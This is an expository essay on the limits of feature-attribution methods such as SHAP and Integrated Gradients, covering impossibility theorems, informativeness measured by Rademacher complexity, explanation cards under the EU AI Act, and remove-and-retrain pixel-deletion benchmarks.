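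The rates in these experiments are frequencies over the cases tested, so a single unfavorable network cannot determine the result as it does in the theorem. Even so, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed near chance in almost all the experiments. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did better on some of the tabular tasks, but every method was near chance on images.

The tabular results are better evidence than the image results that the theorem matters in practice. On tabular data, methods without completeness sometimes extracted information about the same networks that SHAP and Integrated Gradients missed, as one would expect if the requirement to account for a distant reference input caused the failures. The image results fit that explanation less well, because the gradient has no such requirement and failed too. Something else must have contributed, perhaps changes too large for the gradient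 at a single point to predict, and the same problem may have affected SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

The networks were small, and the researchers tested only ten sampled pixels per image. People who look at an attribution map usually care about a region, such as an eye or a watermark, and a method that fails on single pixels could still be useful on regions. The researchers present the results as curves, which show that a line runs close to the diagonal but make it hard to tell how far one method beats another. Small differences would mean little with 20 examples per dataset, because the standard error for 20 independent yes-or-no cases is 11 percentage points when the true rate is 50%. Testing several features and ten networks adds cases, but they are not independent.

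Bilodeau and colleagues found chance-level answers in their experiments on small trained networks, which is a serious result for anyone who uses SHAP for local questions. But the experiments don't establish that the theorem's mechanism caused those answers in each case, and they don't extend to large models. The researchers therefore claim a little too much when they write on their conference poster that the theorem "applies to NNs on real data".

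Good accuracy does not guarantee that a network is well behaved in this respect. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features carry nearly the same information, so that a model can rely on either, different near-optimal models must rank them in opposite orders. Retraining with another random seed may therefore reverse the ranking while barely changing accuracy. The paper proposes averaging attributions over many trained models and reporting such features as tied, which is safer for conclusions about the data but less informative about the one network in use. The theorem concerns rankings of correlated features, not local slopes.

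A more recent experiment had mixed results. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP and Integrated Gradients with direct interventions on features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a language model's internal activity as many features, only a few of which are active at once. These features are the inputs to small classifiers called probes, some linear and some neural networks. The attributions located inserted signals of positive or negative sentiment well above chance, but failed to locate what the researchers deleted. Scores for individual inputs also had an advantage at predicting the direction of a feature's effect, but this advantage vanished when the researchers averaged the scores. An apparent advantage at ranking features by importance reflected how active the features were. Most of the other associations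 between scores and measured effects were no longer significant after statistical correction.

So the theorem doesn't imply that attributions from every trained model are worthless. They can be informative about some interventions but not others, and a user can't tell which from the scores alone.

Molnar also draws confidence from his experience that different interpretation methods usually give a coherent picture of the same model, though he calls this evidence anecdotal. Systematic comparisons have been less encouraging. According to Sarpong and Commey's summary, Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Even strong agreement wouldn't show that the explanations are faithful. In the sparse autoencoder experiment, how closely attribution methods agreed with each other did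 not track how closely they agreed with the effects of interventions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients also agree perfectly on all four one-feature models in the previous section, yet neither can tell whether the model's output is rising or falling.

### Attributions at more than one input

In the theorem, the user has the scores for a single input. In practice, people often compute SHAP scores for a whole dataset and plot each feature's scores against its values. Molnar shows that for a linear regression, these points fall on a line whose slope is the feature's coefficient. For an additive model, which sums a separate curve for each feature, the points trace those curves.

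This is a gap in the theorem's reach, because the models in its proof are themselves additive. With reference input 0, the rising and falling models from the previous section both have a score of 1 at the input 1. At 1.2, the rising model has a score of 1.2 and the falling model a score of 0.8. For each model, the difference between its scores at the two inputs is exactly the local change, which neither score reveals by itself.

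But computing the score at 1.2 requires running the model at 1.2, and the output there already answers the question. The subtraction also stops working when features interact. Consider

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1(4x_2-3)$$

at the input $(1,1)$, with reference input $(0,0)$. The output is 1. Raising $x_1$ to 1.2 raises it to 1.2, so the output clearly increases with $x_1$. To find the SHAP score of $x_1$, we average two contributions. If $x_1$ is switched on first, while $x_2$ is still 0, the output falls from 0 to −3. If $x_2$ comes first, switching on $x_1$ raises the output from 0 to 1. The average is −1. At $(1.2,1)$, the same calculation gives −1.2.

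The score of $x_1$ fell while the output rose, so a user who compared the two scores would draw the wrong conclusion. Integrated Gradients gives the same two scores, −1 and −1.2. The total of both features' scores correctly rises from 1 to 1.2, but by completeness this total is just the change in the prediction. A plot of scores over many inputs can therefore represent a nearly additive model well but be misleading for a model with strong interactions. Molnar acknowledges that interactions make the interpretation trickier.

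### Conditional SHAP and features with few values

Bilodeau and colleagues leave out conditional SHAP, which fills in missing features according to the values of the known ones. It isn't linear in their sense, because one feature can receive credit for the model's use of a correlated feature. But the conditional and marginal versions give identical scores when the features are independent or the model has only one input feature, so the bound applies to both versions in those cases. Conditional SHAP could avoid the bound only by using correlations in the data, which don't show how the model responds when one feature changes alone.

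There is also little experimental reason to treat it as the safe choice. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) compares versions of SHAP that differ in how they fill in missing features, and no version wins on every measure. Filling in zeros does best when the evaluation deletes the features with the highest scores. A filtered conditional version does best when the evaluation inserts those features, and it gives the sparsest explanations, but its scores are unstable under small changes to the input. These results suggest that changing the version exchanges one weakness for another, though they don't measure whether the scores answer local questions.

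The theorem also doesn't cover every on/off feature, but the problem returns when a feature has a third possible value. Suppose a feature can be 0, 1 or 2, its present value is 1, and the reference value is 0. If the model outputs 0 at 0 and 1 at 1, the score is 1 whether the output at 2 is 2 or 0, so a user can't learn from the score what happens at 2.

According to *The Attribution Impossibility*, Huang and Marques-Silva showed in 2024 that SHAP can misrank features even in Boolean models, whose inputs are all true or false. On/off inputs therefore don't guarantee a correct ranking, even though they rule out a distant reference value as the cause of error. For a single on/off feature, a user can simply switch it and run the model again.

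### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the same approach for every kind of feature. Someone who can run a model can change a feature and look at the output. In the recourse question from the previous section, the output either rises or falls throughout the range, so one extra evaluation with the feature raised slightly is enough to show which.

Checking whether the output depends on a feature at all takes more evaluations, because the output might change in only a small part of the range. The procedure in their Theorem 5.1 draws $n$ values at random between $x_j-\delta$ and $x_j+\delta$, runs the model on each, and concludes that the feature matters if any output differs from the original prediction. If the output is constant over the range, none of these outputs can differ, so the specificity is 1.

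The sensitivity depends on how narrow an effect can be. Let $L$ be the steepest slope that the model can have. If the output has changed by $\varepsilon$ at some value of the feature, it can't return to the original prediction within a distance of $\varepsilon/L$ on either side. Every draw in that zone detects the effect. The zone is $2\varepsilon/L$ wide and the whole range is $2\delta$ wide, so each draw has a chance of at least $\varepsilon/(L\delta)$ of landing in it, and

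$$\mathrm{Sens}\ \ge\ 1-\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}.$$

Suppose $\delta=0.2$, $\varepsilon=0.2$ and $L=5$. The range from 0.8 to 1.2 is 0.4 wide and the zone is 0.08 wide, so each draw has a 20% chance of landing in the zone. Eleven draws give a sensitivity of $1-0.8^{11}$, or 91%.

This calculation assumes that the whole zone fits inside the range. If the output stays flat until 1.16 and then climbs by 0.2 to reach its largest change at 1.2, half of the zone lies beyond the end of the range. The chance per draw then drops to 10%, and it takes 22 draws to raise the overall chance above 90%. That is still a modest amount of computation. One Integrated Gradients attribution usually takes about as much or more, although it covers all the features at once.

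Direct querying requires some limit on the slope. Without one, an effect could occupy an arbitrarily small part of the range, and no fixed number of draws would guarantee finding it. A loose limit is safe, but doubling $L$ roughly doubles the number of draws needed. Querying would keep its advantage even if users of the scores also knew the limit. The four models in the previous section all have slopes no steeper than 1.5, so a user who knew that limit still couldn't tell the rising, falling and flat models apart by their scores.

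A user needs far more evaluations to find out whether any combination of changes to several features has an effect, because a draw then has to land in the right zone for every feature at once. Bilodeau and colleagues say that, in an example with ten features, roughly 20,000 evaluations achieve a sensitivity of over 90%. The chance per feature is 0.4, so the chance per draw is $0.4^{10}$, or about one in 9,500. By the formula, 20,000 draws give a sensitivity of 88%, and reaching 90% takes about 22,000, so their number is slightly too low.

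The estimate is far too optimistic if the effect sits in a corner, where every feature is at the end of its range. The chance for each feature then falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and the chance per draw falls to about one in 9.8 million. A 90% chance of finding the effect would take about 22.5 million evaluations. Even in the favourable case, 20 features would take about 210 million, so randomly querying all the pixels in a photograph is infeasible.

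Most practical questions involve fewer features. An applicant may be able to change three things about an application, and an engineer can treat a watermark as one feature instead of several thousand pixels. Testing ten features one at a time takes 220 evaluations at the less favourable rate of 22 per feature, but it misses effects that appear only when two features change together.

Molnar similarly recommends pairing Shapley values with ceteris paribus or ICE plots, which show the model's output as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. These plots are made by querying the model directly at a series of values. The applicant can use such a plot to answer the question about income, while the SHAP score describes how the application compares with the reference data.

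## When an explanation narrows down what the model could be

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues concerns a question the user has chosen, such as whether the output rises with income. Attribution scores could fail to answer that question and still reveal something else about the model. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) therefore ask more generally whether an explanation adds anything to what a user knows about the model once she has seen the prediction.

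How much an explanation narrows down what the model could be depends on what its recipient already knew. By this measure, gradients and SHAP scores add no information if the model could be almost any function, but they add some if the model comes from a simple class or if its provider certifies the explanation for a whole neighbourhood of the input.

### Two sets of candidate models

Suppose a user knows only that a model $f$ belongs to some class $\mathcal F$. After seeing its prediction at the input $x_0$, she can discard every model in the class that predicts something else there. An explanation $\mathcal E(f,x_0)$ may let her discard more. This gives two sets of remaining candidates:

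$$\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in\mathcal F:\ g(x_0)=f(x_0)\},$$

$$\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}=\{g\in\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}:\ \mathcal E(g,x_0)=\mathcal E(f,x_0)\}.$$

An explanation is trivial if the set of candidate models is the same before and after seeing it. Repeating the prediction is trivial, although it is perfectly faithful to the model. Highlighting the largest input value is also trivial, as is any random control, because an explanation made without looking at the model can't rule out any candidate.

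A user may still learn almost nothing from an explanation that excludes only a few candidates. A decision tree, for example, uses yes-or-no questions about single features to sort inputs into boxes, or "leaves", and returns a constant for each leaf. Its gradient is therefore zero everywhere except at the edges of the leaves. Learning that the gradient at $x_0$ is zero excludes only the trees that have an edge exactly there. Günther and colleagues therefore call an explanation informative only if $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$ is less complex than $\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}$, measuring complexity by how well a set of functions can fit random labels.

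### Fitting random labels

This measure, the Rademacher complexity, is standard in the theory of machine learning. Draw $n$ inputs from the data distribution and toss a fair coin for each to give it a label $\sigma_i$ of +1 or −1. Then find the function in the set whose outputs agree best with the labels, and average the result over many draws:

$$R_n(\mathcal F)=\mathbb E_{x}\,\mathbb E_{\sigma}\ \sup_{g\in\mathcal F}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,g(x_i).$$

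The symbol "sup" stands for the highest value over the set. If the outputs lie between −1 and 1, a set that can match any labels has complexity 1. A set with only one function has complexity 0, because a fixed function agrees with coin tosses as often as it disagrees, on average.

The gradient is informative for straight lines with slopes between −1 and 1. Suppose the prediction at the input 1 is 1, and a single point $x$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. If its label is +1, the best line rises towards $x$ and scores $1+|x-1|$. If the label is −1, the best line falls towards $x$ and scores $-1+|x-1|$. The average of the two scores is $|x-1|$, which averages 1/2 over all positions of $x$, so the complexity is 1/2. Once the user learns the gradient, only one line remains and the complexity drops to 0.

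Now suppose the lines can have tiny ripples. Adding $0.001\sin(10{,}000(x-1))$ to a line changes the output by at most 0.001 and leaves the prediction at 1 unchanged, but it adds 10 to the slope there. If the class includes small ripples of any steepness, the slope at 1 no longer determines the underlying line.

Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative for such rippled lines, for polynomials of unlimited degree, and for all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1. The proof for differentiable functions starts with a function that fits the random labels well and changes it only in a tiny neighbourhood of $x_0$, so that its gradient at $x_0$ matches the explanation. The random points almost surely lie outside a small enough neighbourhood, so the function fits their labels as well as before.

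This is consistent with the earlier result that the gradient succeeds for sufficiently small changes, because the user can't know how small a change has to be. Rademacher complexity measures what she learns about inputs drawn from the data, and a correct statement about a neighbourhood of unknown size adds nothing to that.

### SHAP on shallow and deep trees

SHAP uses the model's outputs far from $x_0$, so changing the function near the input does not settle whether a SHAP score narrows down what the model could be. A tree with one feature shows what a score can imply about the model. Let the feature be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, let the outputs lie between −1 and 1, and let the prediction at the input 0 be 1. If SHAP gives the feature a score of 0.5, completeness implies that the model's average output is also 0.5.

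Suppose the user knows that the tree has at most one split, so it outputs one constant below the split and another above it. If the user knows only the prediction, the tree could still match either label at a random point, by staying at 1 throughout or by dropping to −1 just before the point, so the complexity for one random point is 1. Knowing the average severely restricts which trees are possible. To output −1 at 0.3, the tree would have to drop to −1 at or before 0.3 and stay there to the end, which would make its average at most −0.4. Averaged over all positions of the point, the complexity falls to about 0.53, so the SHAP score is informative.

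A tree with unlimited splits can drop to −1 in a narrow interval around 0.3, return immediately, and adjust its outputs elsewhere until the average is 0.5. It can fit any number of random points this way, whatever their labels, so the complexity stays at 1 and the same score is uninformative.

The general proof is similar. With several features, the marginal SHAP scores at $x_0$ depend only on the average output and on the outputs at inputs that share at least one feature value with $x_0$. Points drawn from a continuous distribution almost never share a value, so a deep enough tree can fit their labels in tiny leaves that contain none of the inputs SHAP depends on. A tree of depth at most $K$ has at most $2^K$ leaves, and Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is informative for such trees when the sample is large enough.

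SHAP is uninformative even for additive models if each feature's curve can be a deep tree. In an additive model, a feature's SHAP score is the height of its curve at the feature's current value, minus the curve's average. Knowing this doesn't narrow down the rest of the curve, because a deep tree can jump at any other value.

This proof does not cover features with only a few possible values. If the model is constant on each cell of a grid that the user knows, and data occur in every cell, SHAP is informative when the sample size is at least the number of cells minus one. Ten features with three levels each produce 59,049 cells, so the guarantee requires at least 59,048 points.

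Günther and colleagues prove nothing about Integrated Gradients, but they suggest that it might behave differently from the plain gradient because its path crosses more of the space. With a small change, however, their gradient argument also covers Integrated Gradients when there is a single reference input and at least two features. Take a smooth function that fits the random labels. Inside a thin tube around the line from the reference input to $x_0$, replace that function with the original model, blending the two at the tube's edge. Integrated Gradients uses only the slopes on that line, so the scores match the original model's. The random points almost surely miss the line, so a thin enough tube leaves the fit unchanged. Integrated Gradients is therefore uninformative for smooth functions in general. The argument doesn't carry over directly to versions that average over many reference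 inputs, because their paths can fill a region that contains random points.

### Facts that the measure does not count

An uninformative explanation can still contain facts. As in the example above, SHAP scores and the prediction together give the model's exact average output, even if the model is a deep tree. But that average doesn't help predict the output at a particular new input.

Correlated features are a more troubling case. Suppose two features take the values −1 and 1 equally often and are always equal in the data. The user knows that the model's outputs lie between −1 and 1 and average zero, and that its prediction at $(1,1)$ is 1. Marginal SHAP scores of 1 and 0 are then possible only for the model that returns $x_1$. From these scores, an engineer can learn which feature the model uses. But all the candidate models agree on every input that occurs in the data, so ruling out all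 but one does not reduce the complexity, and the explanation counts as uninformative.

Anchors, which are explanations in the form of a rule such as "income above €40,000 and no missed payments", also score poorly on this measure. An anchor's precision is the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same decision as $x_0$. For deep trees, anchors count as uninformative unless their precision is 100%. Yet if the precision is 99%, a user who predicts the same decision for a random person covered by the rule will be right 99% of the time. This discrepancy arises because the formula uses the best-fitting function for each sample separately, and a deep tree can place its 1% of exceptions exactly on the sampled points.

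Günther and colleagues claim more than their theorems prove when they write that one "cannot deduce any tangible information" from explanations of complex models without further assurances. The proofs do rule out guarantees about the model's outputs at new data points. By their account, no finite number of such explanations would provide those guarantees.

In another respect, the measure is lenient because it counts any reduction in complexity, however small. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet say how much an explanation reveals, and they call working this out the obvious next step.

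### Vouching for a whole neighbourhood

Gradients become informative if the model class limits both how steep the model can be and how fast its slope can change. A limit on steepness alone isn't enough, since a fine ripple can stay within it and still make the local gradient differ from the overall slope. If the slope changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, then moving one feature by $r$ changes the output by $r$ times the gradient, plus or minus $\beta r^2/2$. With a gradient of 1, $\beta=2$ and $r=0.2$, the output rises by between 0.16 and 0.24, a range that a loan applicant could use.

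Some useful models meet the condition. Günther and colleagues cite work on image classifiers that combine high accuracy with low curvature. But the user needs to know $\beta$, and she cannot learn it from the gradient.

A provider can also keep the class of models rich and certify the explanation instead. A certified gradient comes with a radius and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within it, so the calculation above holds there. This makes the gradient informative for all differentiable functions with a known limit on their steepness.

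Counterfactual explanations show the same contrast. A counterfactual is a changed input that would get the other decision, such as the same application with higher savings. Most programs search nearby for such an input and stop when they find one. The result reveals the decision at one other point, which is uninformative for rich classes such as all differentiable functions. If the program guarantees that it has found the nearest such input, the user also learns that no closer input gets the other decision. That is informative even for the class of all continuous functions.

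An informative explanation therefore requires either a simple class of functions or a statement about a whole region. The function itself doesn't have to be simple, despite the paper's title.

A follow-up paper, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026), proves that SHAP scores can become informative in this way too. The provider names a region around the input and a tolerance for each feature, and certifies that no score changes by more than its tolerance within the region. By completeness, the output there cannot change by more than the sum of the tolerances. With ten features and a tolerance of 0.02 each, the output stays within 0.2 of the prediction. The explanation is informative if data occur in the region and the tolerances are small enough. Most of the information comes from the certificate, and the user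 still can't tell from it whether raising a particular feature would raise the output.

The follow-up illustrates that remaining problem with a model that predicts heart disease. For one patient and the 50 most similar patients, the SHAP scores for age rise with age, so a doctor would expect the predicted risk to rise with age too. But when the researchers increased only this patient's age, the predicted risk fell. The scores of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, can also change with age, and a plot of the age scores doesn't show those changes.

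The plot can be trusted to the extent that each score depends only on its own feature. If the other features account for a variance of at most $\varepsilon$ in each score within the region, an additive model approximates the real one there with a mean squared error of at most $d^2\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the number of features. With ten features, if the others cause a standard deviation of 0.01 in each score, the root-mean-square error in the output can be up to 0.1.

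The researchers propose that providers issue each explanation with an "explanation card" that states in plain language what a user may conclude from it. Their SHAP card adds a band to the plot. To draw it, the provider varies the age of every patient in the region and records the largest and smallest changes in the prediction. A narrow band means the plot describes the model well, while a wide band means the doctor should not use the plot. The card works because the provider has queried the model directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

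Another card advises a rejected loan applicant in a German credit dataset to raise her savings to 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, this advice holds as long as she doesn't open a checking account, and other changes, such as a new job, could alter the decision. Nobody has tested whether such cards prevent misreadings, and Günther and colleagues leave user studies to future work.

### Three earlier limits

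Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight explanation methods all fit a linear model to the original one. They include Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP, a common way of estimating SHAP scores. The methods differ in the neighbourhood where they fit the linear model and in how they measure its error. For $x^2$ at the input 1, the gradient gives a line with slope 2, which is accurate close to 1 but gives −1 instead of 0 at the input 0. Integrated Gradients with reference input 0 gives a line with slope 1, which is right at both 0 and 1 but gives 1.2 instead of 1.44 at 1.2. Han and colleagues also prove that every explanation has some neighbourhood where its largest error is at least as big as the worst error of the best linear model overall. This implies that we can't say which method is best without specifying the neighbourhood. The theorem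 is about how well an explanation fits a given model, not how many other models would have produced the same explanation.

In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove that for some continuous models, no attribution method can always point users in a direction that achieves their goal without jumping when the input changes slightly. Suppose the model is $x^2$ and a user who can move by at most 1 wants to raise the output by 0.5. Left of −0.25 she must move left, right of 0.25 she must move right, and in between either direction works. Scores that change from negative to positive without jumping must pass through zero in between, where they give no direction although she has two good options. Unlike the 2024 theorem, this result covers every attribution method, complete or not. Useful advice is still possible, since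 a counterfactual can always point to the nearest input that achieves the goal. The result also limits what certificates can offer, because a provider can certify advice as stable only where it is stable. Near zero in this example, the provider would do better to report both directions, as Fokkema and colleagues also suggest.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) proves that no map with one score per input feature can satisfy both completeness and a property called weak dependence. Weak dependence means that, within a region where a network is linear, the scores depend only on the network's slopes and constant there, and not on where in the region the input lies. If completeness means that the scores sum to the change in output, the two properties conflict because the prediction changes as the input moves through such a region, so the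 sum of the scores must change too. For the rising model in the earlier examples, a complete score is 1 at the input 1 and 1.2 at the input 1.2, while the gradient is 1 at both. Srinivas and Fleuret satisfy both properties by adding scores for the network's individual neurons. Their theorem doesn't establish what a user can infer from a method that has only one of the properties.

### The right to an explanation in the EU AI Act

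Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. According to the explanation cards paper, the right covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk system in any Annex III category but one. The decision must have legal effects or a similarly significant impact that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She may then demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

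Günther and colleagues (2025) find it hard to imagine that current methods could be appropriate under the Act. They argue that unless the model is guaranteed to be simple or the explanation locally stable, the person cannot draw any reliable conclusion from the explanation, and that legislators surely did not intend this. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, had already argued on legal, philosophical and technical grounds against using such methods to meet legal duties to explain. As their title indicates, their argument is limited to situations where the provider and the recipient have opposing interests, whereas the 2025 proofs also hold when the provider is honest.

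The proofs don't settle the legal question, because Article 86 requires an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, and doesn't mention feature scores or the model's behaviour at other inputs. A bank could describe how it used a credit score and which information counted against the applicant. It might also defend SHAP as a way to identify those elements, by citing Molnar's view that the scores explain a contrast with the average applicant. The applicant could reply that an explanation is hardly meaningful if she can't tell what would have changed the decision. The outcome depends on how courts interpret "meaningful", a term legal scholars are still debating.

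The 2026 paper makes a milder claim, only that explanation cards could help with duties under Articles 13 and 86. Article 13 requires providers to give the organisations using a high-risk system enough information to interpret its output. Günther and colleagues propose that providers supply the cards under this article. The organisations could then use them to prepare the explanations they owe under Article 86. The paper also notes that Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. The EU's data protection regulation already requires some form of explanation for decisions made entirely by automated means, and the paper cites the Court of Justice's 2025 judgment in the *Dun & Bradstreet* case.

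Regulation 2026/1744, which amends the Act, postpones the requirements on high-risk systems in Articles 8 to 15, including Article 13. They apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems under Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products that other EU safety laws cover. Article 86 is not among those articles, so these dates don't by themselves determine when people can first invoke it.

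## Removing highlighted pixels and comparing with a random ranking

A removal test checks how an attribution map ranks pixels, whereas the results so far concern what a user can infer from the value of a score. Researchers delete the highest-scoring pixels of each photograph and measure how far the network's accuracy falls. If the map ranks the important pixels highest, accuracy should fall further than when they delete the same number of pixels at random.

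In the best-known version of this test, Integrated Gradients did worse than random deletion. Later work has made that result much harder to interpret, because the outcome depends on what researchers replace the deleted pixels with, whether they delete the highest-ranked pixels or keep only those, and whether the random control deletes scattered pixels or a solid block.

### Two reasons for a drop in accuracy

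Deleting a pixel means replacing it with a fill, such as black or the dataset's average colour. Accuracy may then fall because the important pixels are gone or, as Sundararajan and colleagues objected, only because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tested how much of the drop in accuracy occurs because the altered images are unfamiliar to the network. They used ResNet-50, a common image classifier, and ImageNet, about 1.3 million labelled photographs. The network classified 76.68% of unaltered test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new networks on images altered in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore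 still held most of the information needed to name the object, but the original network couldn't use it.

Without retraining, almost any ranking appears to work. Gradients and Integrated Gradients lowered accuracy quickly in this experiment, but so did random deletion. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, cite a similar finding by Srinivas and Fleuret that random scores perform about as well as attribution methods when the highest-scoring pixels are deleted first. Both teams therefore delete the lowest-scoring pixels first and check that the output barely changes.

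### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues instead made retraining part of the test, which they call ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It has four steps:

1. Train a network on the original images and compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
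4. Repeat the procedure with rankings that ignore the network, and compare the accuracies.

Lower accuracy counts as a better result for the map. One control ranks the pixels at random. The other is a Sobel filter, a fixed formula that gives high scores to edges in the picture.

The researchers tested 18 ways of ranking pixels, which did not include SHAP, on ImageNet, Food-101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of birds, labelled by species). They trained five networks for each ranking, dataset and removal level, which makes 1,350 networks for the removal test alone. The basic methods were the gradient, Integrated Gradients with a black reference image, and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. The researchers also combined each basic method with SmoothGrad and two variants of it, using 15 noisy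 copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, after the removal of 90% of the pixels.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (No pixels removed) | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random pixels | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Edge filter | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
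| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, on gradients | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, on Integrated Gradients | 29.41 | 27.81 | 14.93 |
| VarGrad, on gradients | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |
| VarGrad, on Integrated Gradients | 25.25 | 25.15 | 16.43 |

On Birdsnap, deleting the 90% of pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked highest lowered accuracy by about 6 percentage points, while deleting a random 90% lowered it by about 29. Integrated Gradients did worse than a random ranking on all three datasets at all five removal levels, and so did the plain gradient. Hooker and colleagues write that this also holds for guided backpropagation, but in their figures it did slightly better than random at the 10% level on every dataset. Ordinary SmoothGrad didn't help Integrated Gradients, since accuracy on Birdsnap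 with 90% of pixels removed rose to 64.54%. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad beat the random ranking by a wide margin.

Two other teams got similar results for Integrated Gradients. Khakzar and colleagues ran ROAR on Birdsnap and on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny images, and found that the main features of the object were still visible after the top pixels were removed. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, included DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks. When they removed CIFAR-10 pixels in the order ranked by DeepSHAP, Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels were gone. But the researchers compare these methods with other attribution methods, not with a random ranking. If random deletion reduces accuracy on CIFAR-10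 as steadily as it does on the three larger datasets, DeepSHAP would do worse than random there too, but that is a guess about one approximation of SHAP on one small dataset.

### What a retrained network can and can't show

A ranking with no information should match the random control. These rankings do consistently worse, so something about how they select pixels for removal must preserve what a new network needs.

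One problem is that the new network is a different model from the one the map explains. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that ROAR is still meaningful. If accuracy drops, they reason, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. If it doesn't drop, the pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may carry the same information, so a bad ROAR result is weaker evidence than a good one.

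To validate the procedure, they built artificial data with 16 features, only four of which contain the signal that determines the label. They then ranked the features in the worst order, with the twelve uninformative ones first. When they removed features in this order without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all twelve were gone.

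But the linear model did rely on the twelve features. All 16 features share a common noise, and those that contain nothing else are useful for subtracting it. A smaller case makes this plain. Let the label be the sign of $z$, let $\eta$ be the noise, and let the features be

$$x_1=z+\eta,\qquad x_2=z+2\eta,\qquad x_3=\eta.$$

A model that computes $x_1-x_3$ recovers $z$ exactly, so it gets every label right. Replacing $x_3$ with its average, zero, changes the model's output to $z+\eta$. If $z$ and $\eta$ are independent and follow the same bell curve around zero, accuracy falls to 75%, so this model relies on $x_3$. But a new model trained on only $x_1$ and $x_2$ can compute $2x_1-x_2=z$ and still get every label right, so removing $x_3$ in ROAR does not lower accuracy.

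Retraining corrects for the strangeness of the altered images, but the test then measures how much information about the label remains in the altered data, which can differ from the information the original network used.

### Pixels with negative scores

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) attributes the poor result of Integrated Gradients mainly to the signs of its scores. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores first, so those with large negative scores stay until last, even though they also matter to the network and many lie on the object.

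A pixel can get a negative score even if it supports the right answer. Classifiers usually compute a raw score for each class and then convert these into probabilities that sum to one. With two classes, if the raw scores without a certain patch of fur are 2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", the probability of "cat" is 88%. If the fur adds 1 to "cat" and 2 to "dog", the raw scores become 3 and 2, and the probability of "cat" falls to 73%. An attribution for that probability therefore gives the fur a negative score, although fur is evidence for a cat. Once the clearest cat pixels are removed from every cat picture, a new network can learn to recognise cats by the fur.

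In one example with Integrated Gradients, Cai and colleagues ranked the pixels by the absolute value of their scores. Accuracy after retraining was 6% lower than with random removal, so the method beat the random ranking. Hooker and colleagues had earlier removed the signs by squaring the scores, and the basic methods in their experiments also went from worse than random to slightly better. Integrated Gradients is therefore worse than random only when pixels are ranked by their signed scores. Ignoring the signs gives it a small advantage over random, much smaller than that of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad.

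Cai and colleagues recommend keeping the top pixels and removing the rest, because this tests whether the highest-scoring pixels are informative without requiring all the others to be useless. Hooker and colleagues had also run this version and dismissed it as a poor way to tell methods apart, but their Birdsnap figures are useful to compare with those from the removal test. Each row gives the accuracy of a network trained on a tenth of the pixels.

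| Ranking | Top tenth kept | Bottom tenth kept |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 37.24 | 38.12 |
| Integrated Gradients | 62.64 | 60.30 |
| SmoothGrad on Integrated Gradients | 65.36 | 64.54 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared on Integrated Gradients | 55.89 | 14.93 |

When the researchers kept the top tenth of pixels, Integrated Gradients beat the random control by 25 points, although the same scores fail the removal test. The bottom tenth was almost as useful, however, so the high scores did not separate informative pixels from uninformative ones. One would expect this if the lowest-ranked pixels are strongly negative ones on the object. SmoothGrad-Squared separates the two ends far better, but its top tenth is less useful than that of Integrated Gradients, so the order of the methods depends on which half of the table one reads.

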